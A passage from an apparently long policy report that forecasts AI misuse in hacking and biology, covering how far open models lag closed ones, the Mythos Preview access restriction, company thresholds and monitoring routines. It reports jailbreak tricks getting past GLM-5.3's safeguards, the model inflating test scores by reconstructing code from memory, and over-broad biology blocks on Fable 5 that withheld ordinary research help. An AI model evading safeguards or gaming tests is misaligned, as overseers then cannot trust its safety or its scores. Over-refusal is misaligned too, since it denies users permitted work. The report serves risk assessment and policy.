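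Forecasts that extend a trend also miss sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so someone extending the trend would have expected a model that good in about November 2026.

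The jump was in building exploits for known flaws. It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in an average month of 2025, but they were also spending far more on searching. In the heavily checked program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. A forecast for "AI hacking" could therefore be seven months late for building exploits but about right for finding new flaws.

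### Waiting for open-weight models to catch up

Companies can restrict who uses a closed model, but not an open-weight one that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models usually match closed ones after a certain number of months, adding that lag to a closed model's release date gives an estimate of when the restrictions will stop working.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. The tasks ranged from the level of someone with a technical background but little security experience to that of a specialist with over ten years in the field. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between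 January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few networks. The true lag may be slightly shorter because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

Other estimates are fairly close. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months for open models in general. On tests of general ability, the lag looks shorter but seems to have grown. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average of four months for the period since January 2026.

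A model that anyone can download may still need expensive computers to run. Epoch AI estimates that the best models that run on a home graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. It based this on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the lag for hacking could be longer.

With these lags, it is possible to predict when an open model would match Mythos Preview:

| Lag | Source | Predicted date |
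|---|---|---|
| 3 months, general ability, 2025 | Epoch AI | July 2026 |
| 4 months, general ability, 2026 | Epoch AI | August 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months, hacking, 2026 | AISI | August to November 2026 |
| 5.7 months, hacking | Lyptus Research | Late September 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months, hacking, 2025 | AISI | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Up to a year, home graphics card | Epoch AI | By April 2027 |

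AISI warned against relying on this kind of prediction. Its measurements predate the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which open models might take longer to repeat. If open models kept to the old trend, the seven months that Mythos Preview was ahead of it would be added to the usual lag, giving a date between March and June 2027.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

The July prediction was wrong. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. Given 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it produced no exploits that took full control, while the best models produced about 20. It finished AISI's network in one of ten attempts.

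GLM-5.3 came next, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, ahead of two newer American models. That result is weak evidence that it had caught up with Mythos Preview, because the best models were already close to the highest score CyberGym allows. On a harder test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models.

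On 29 September, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that openly available models with similar abilities now existed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. By this account, AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was correct.

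Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates it as equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks and that the model completed three of them at least once. If GLM-5.3 made the same number of attempts at each attack, its success rate was at most 23%. Mythos Preview's rate on Irregular's test was 29.2%, though the two models may not have faced exactly the same attacks.

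GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability. Irregular tested whether the model could spot flaws planted in open-source code, and found that it had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Doing so would help much less with private software that the model had never seen. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so it is unclear how much this affects the comparison.

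An open model that could build complete exploits alone arrived on time, but one as good as Mythos Preview had probably not arrived by October, so whether the lag forecast succeeded depends on which of these it was predicting. The first matters more for novices, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the job.

A crossing can also come before or after the release of a downloadable model. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, closed models that anyone could buy could already solve RAND's simple hacking challenges, so novices didn't need to wait for an open model. The wait mattered more with Mythos Preview, because only selected organisations could use it. But running a model like GLM-5.3 on rented computers takes some technical skill, so a novice may have to wait until someone offers it through a simple website.

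### What 77 forecasters expected in the laboratory

While Active Site was running its laboratory trial in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the answers of virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table shows each group's median forecast of how many beginners would finish the core tasks.

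| Group | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were nearly double the actual result for beginners without AI and five times the actual result for beginners with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate group. They were far too optimistic even about beginners without AI, which suggests that they underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. The 15 most accurate forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists among them. However, the groups were small, so chance could explain the differences between them.

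In an earlier FRI survey, experts made the opposite mistake. In the winter of 2024–25, most of them predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on written troubleshooting questions until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they predicted. Experts then expected models with such good test results to help beginners much more than they did.

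These errors can partly cancel out. Someone who thought in 2024 that good test scores were six years away, and that beginners would succeed in the laboratory soon after, would have given a later date for that success than someone who knew how quickly the scores would rise. The first person might turn out to be closer, for the wrong reasons. Because a single date can hide two large mistakes, it is worth asking experts about each step separately.

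After seeing the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. They now expected 7% of beginners with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because newer models give better advice, and if everyone had started with a workable plan, about 14% of the group with models might have finished, which is more than the forecast for 2030.

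The forecasters distinguished success in a laboratory from an attack. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, and it fell to 0.2% when they learned the result. If a new trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, they would raise it to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in the trial would only about double their original estimate. The estimate also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices.

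### Two older lists of threats

Experts have also tried to predict misuse across many technologies at once. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, 2018) looked at AI that existed or seemed plausible within five years, or by February 2023. It predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper and let less skilled people carry them out. Its examples included imitating people's voices, writing personalised phishing messages and automating attacks on software.

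Voice imitation became available to novices just before the forecast period ended, when ElevenLabs opened in January 2023. ChatGPT, which could write a convincing personal message for anyone, had come out two months earlier. Hacking took longer, and the first good evidence that an agent could do the work for a novice dates from April 2026, three years after the period ended. The report treated fake video mainly as a political threat, but its use for sexual abuse became common first.

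The report has a respectable record of identifying threats, and five years was a reasonable guess for some of them. But the researchers were describing what seemed plausible and did not date each threat separately, so a forecaster could not have used the report to tell that the voice threat would arrive three years before the hacking threat.

In 2020 researchers at University College London published a ranking of 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years. Participants from universities, government, the police and industry judged each crime by its harm, profit, how easy it would be and how hard it would be to stop. They ranked fake audio and video highest. That was a good choice, but it partly described the present, because the Telegram bot had already produced fake nudes of about 100,000 women by that summer.

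The rest of the ranking fits events less well. Participants put driverless vehicles used as weapons in the top group and hacking by AI systems in the middle one. Six years later, attacks with AI agents are widespread, while attacks with driverless cars have not become common. The ranking wasn't meant to predict the order of events, and a crime could rank highly for its harm while still being far off, so forecasters who want dates need to ask experts for them directly.

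### A dated forecast for browser exploits

The price formula can also be used for a forecast that has not yet been tested. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each, working from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, it will reach $100 in October 2027. It would reach $100 in September 2027 at 13-fold a year, about April 2028 at 5-fold, and the end of 2029 at Zhu's much slower rate.

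An estimate based on how long models on home computers take to catch up gives an earlier date. If models that run on a home graphics card match GLM-5.3 within a year of its release, someone with such a card could attempt the same work by August 2027 for little more than the cost of electricity. But a home computer is slow, and it might take so long to produce each exploit that users get the fix first.

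All these dates are for people who already have the skill to guide the model. The crossing to novices could come later than any of them, or earlier if agents take over the skilled steps while the price is still high.

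## Whether a warning leaves time to act

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it. The time left over is:

time to spare = lead time − time to notice the signal − time to respond

With dangerous AI capabilities, the lead time is often the gap between a closed model and the first open-weight model that matches it. AISI put that gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking and describes it as time for defenders to prepare. A company can patch a dangerous flaw in that time, but many other responses take a year or more.

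### How long responses take

CISA's advice to patch within as little as three days applies only to the most dangerous flaws. Companies take much longer to fix the rest, closing a median of 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. At that pace, and with no new flaws, 51% would still be open after four months and 31% after seven, and fixing 90% would take about 14 months. Companies often fix the worst flaws first, so the danger should fall faster than the number of open flaws.

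Banks have been slow to change how they verify customers. A journalist got past his bank's voice check with a cloned voice in February 2023, and 13 months later OpenAI was still urging banks to phase out such checks.

Legal responses vary most in how long they take. American regulators made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal within weeks of the fake Biden calls, by applying an existing law. New laws take longer. New York passed its law on 3D printers 13 years after the Liberator, and the requirement can't begin before 2029. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect more than seven years after DeepNude. These delays partly reflect a lack of interest, since legislators were not working on the problems the whole time.

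CSIS reports that the US health department released a framework in 2023 for screening orders of synthetic DNA. An update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

| Response | Time taken | Fits into 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one dangerous flaw | As little as 3 days | Yes |
| Apply an existing law to cloned voices | Weeks | Yes |
| Fix 90% of a typical company's open flaws | About 14 months | No |
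| Phase out voice checks at banks | Over 13 months | No |
| Update American guidance on DNA screening | At least a year past the deadline | No |
| Bring New York's printer law into effect | At least 2½ years after it passed | No |

Most of these are single examples, so they give only a rough idea of what is typical. But they suggest that slow responses have to start while the evidence is still weak. The clearest sign that novices would soon clone voices came less than a month ahead, far too late for the banks to respond, and the earlier signs didn't show when it would happen.

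### Tripwires and company thresholds

Deciding in advance how to respond to a capability can save time when it appears. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed six capabilities that should trigger costly safeguards. The first is the ability to match a human expert in advising someone who has a college education but no deep expertise. With that advice, the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

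Karnofsky chose capabilities that could plausibly cause at least $10 billion of damage, so his list would not have covered fake nudes. He also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that researchers could in principle run within about a year. For the first tripwire, the AI would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Active Site's laboratory trial came close to such a test in 2025, and most of the novices failed.

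AI companies had already begun to write help for novices into their own rules:

- Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats.
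- Google's framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, covered a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Google has revised the framework since.

None of these passages specifies how many novices would have to succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Out of a million novices, 0.01% is 100 people.

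In practice, the companies have acted when they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the line. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards for this reason, after tests that included trials with people, expert reviews and virology tasks. It has treated later models the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these results for Claude Mythos 5.1:

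| Test | Result | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |

The first two results are above the line and the third is far below it, although Anthropic doubts that the third test shows whether a design would work. None of the three tests put a novice in a laboratory, and this kind of evidence led forecasters to expect too much of beginners in 2025. Acting on the results is still reasonable, because a full laboratory trial might not finish before the next model comes out.

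OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds without reference to novices. Its High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at this level and later announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, the next level up. Anthropic tests models for hacking and restricts such use, but its policy has no equivalent threshold. Both companies do include novices in their rules for biology, where no harmful capability is known to have passed from experts to novices. Such a shift has probably happened in hacking.

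A company also now commits to less when its model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause.

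Companies can also fail to apply safeguards they have announced. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Contractors are easier to identify than the general public, but a safeguard that nobody checks may not be working when the company needs it.

### What the Mythos Preview restriction achieved

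Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company acting on a warning about hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to selected organisations that defend or run important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

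Anthropic spent part of that time building safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they flag a request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

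The defenders' achievements are harder to judge. Anthropic reported that Glasswing had helped to secure critically important software but did not say how many flaws had been fixed. Heavier searching may partly explain the jump in serious flaws recorded that May. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch, and a company working at the median pace would have fixed only about 30% of its open flaws in nine weeks.

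Defenders' head start lasted until people could download a model that built complete exploits on its own. Fable 5 did not end it in June, because its safeguards blocked hacking requests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and by late September Anthropic had acknowledged that the model could do this. Defenders had between four and six months, enough to patch the most important software but not to replace old systems in hospitals or small companies.

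The restriction delayed access to much better exploit-building, but it did not delay simple attacks, because models already on sale could carry them out. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

### Adapting or restricting

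People who value such intervals disagree about how to use them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models from spreading at all, by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic but thinks this strategy would fail.

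Her argument depends on the cost of reproducing any particular ability, which keeps falling even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. Because so few companies can afford that training, a government can keep track of them. But to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid, it would have to control large computing centres first, then small companies and eventually home computers. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

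Toner would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen DNA orders, prepare vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and help infrastructure companies improve their security. She supports short delays to the release of open models and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for reducing the harm from capabilities that spread, to complement controls on which systems companies build.

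The main difficulty, as Toner admits, is that the buffer between a closed model and comparable open ones may be too short. If a project takes 24 months and open models catch up in six, work has to start 18 months before the closed model exists. Adaptation then depends on a forecast that may be wrong. Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that longer delays are the only other way to make time for slow measures.

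In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most, and that enforcing them would require licences for new models and limits on open ones. They prefer protections that work wherever an attack comes from, such as security testing for schools and hospitals. They call Glasswing important but insufficient on its own. They concede that their preferred approach needs a government that can pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies, which the United States has found difficult.

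The Mythos Preview case supports the estimate of a few months, but only for a restriction by one company. Nobody has tried a worldwide restriction, so its effect is unknown. The missed deadline for DNA screening is a warning for supporters of restrictions, because the extra time is wasted if governments don't use it.

### Whether to watch experts first

Critics of novice thresholds argue that skilled people benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can spot bad answers. By the time novices succeed, experts may already have been more dangerous for months. Trained people also carried out the best-known biological attacks in the United States.

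There is some evidence for this. In hacking, a state-sponsored group had an agent do most of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, five months before RAND's agent solved its challenges. In biology, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In a test, the company's science fellows tried to plan a biological attack with Mythos 5.1. They needed their expertise to get useful answers, and people without it tended to miss the model's mistakes.

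A small gain for novices could matter more than a large gain for experts because there are many more novices. Experts are also harder to study, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience start from very different levels. Researchers could deal with this by comparing each expert's work with and without AI on similar tasks.

If only experts benefit, a company can check the identity and purpose of people who want advanced help. If novices benefit, it needs safeguards for every user, and defenders have to prepare for many more attackers. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately. Gains among experts could then serve as the early warning, and trials with novices could show whether the capability had spread.

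### The costs of warning

Acting on a warning makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost:

chance that the warning is right × harm prevented > cost of responding

If half of all warnings are right, which is roughly the share in the small historical count, the harm a response would prevent if the warning is right should be more than twice the burden it imposes. This favours measures such as patching, which have other benefits and are worth doing even if the warning is false.

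The safeguards on Fable 5 are an example of a precaution that hindered legitimate research. At first, Anthropic had the older model answer most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still blocked riskier subjects such as virology. By then, researchers had gone about two months without the best model for much of their ordinary work. This was tolerable because Anthropic could reverse its decision more easily than a law could be reversed.

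Publishing a warning can also advertise the capability, as Vice's article about DeepNude did. But defenders can't look for a tool they have never heard of, and criminals were already using Artex when the FBI named it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the result, the date and the skill required, and to give the tool's name and working details only to people who need them. Naming a tool helps defenders once it is in wide use, because secrecy then protects few people.

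### A minimal monitoring routine

A government institute could monitor one capability with five measurements. Before taking them, it should choose the task and decide which result will count as a signal, so that nobody can change that criterion afterwards.

| What to count | How often | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate and cost of the best closed models on the whole task | At every major release | First complete success | Warn defenders privately; start slow measures |
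| The same for open-weight models | At every major release | Matches the closed model that gave the first signal | Assume that company restrictions no longer work; finish urgent patches |
| Steps that the easiest tool leaves to the user | Monthly | The tool takes over the hardest step | Run a trial with novices at once |
| Share of novices who finish the task with current tools | Twice a year | Exceeds a limit set in advance | Require safeguards for all users; issue a public warning |
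| Hosted services and incidents involving novices | Monthly | A service does the harmful task, or unconnected novices cause harm | Act against the service; help victims |

Testing at fixed intervals would miss too much. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking test between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, and announced this in December. That was four months before RAND's agent solved its challenges, so the warning was early enough to be useful.

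Trials with novices also need to be faster. RAND's began in September 2025, and the results came out more than eight months later, which is longer than open models now take to catch up. A smaller trial that reported within weeks would be less precise but more useful as a warning. If about eight of 77 people (10%) completed a task, a few of them could easily have done so by chance. Such a result should lead to a larger trial and safeguards that are easy to reverse.

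The limit should depend on the harm. For simple attacks on neglected websites, an institute might wait to act until a quarter of novices succeed. For building a dangerous virus, even 1% could be too many, and no trial of ordinary size could rule out a success rate that low. The institute would have to act on earlier signals, such as better plans from novices or clear gains among people with some laboratory training.
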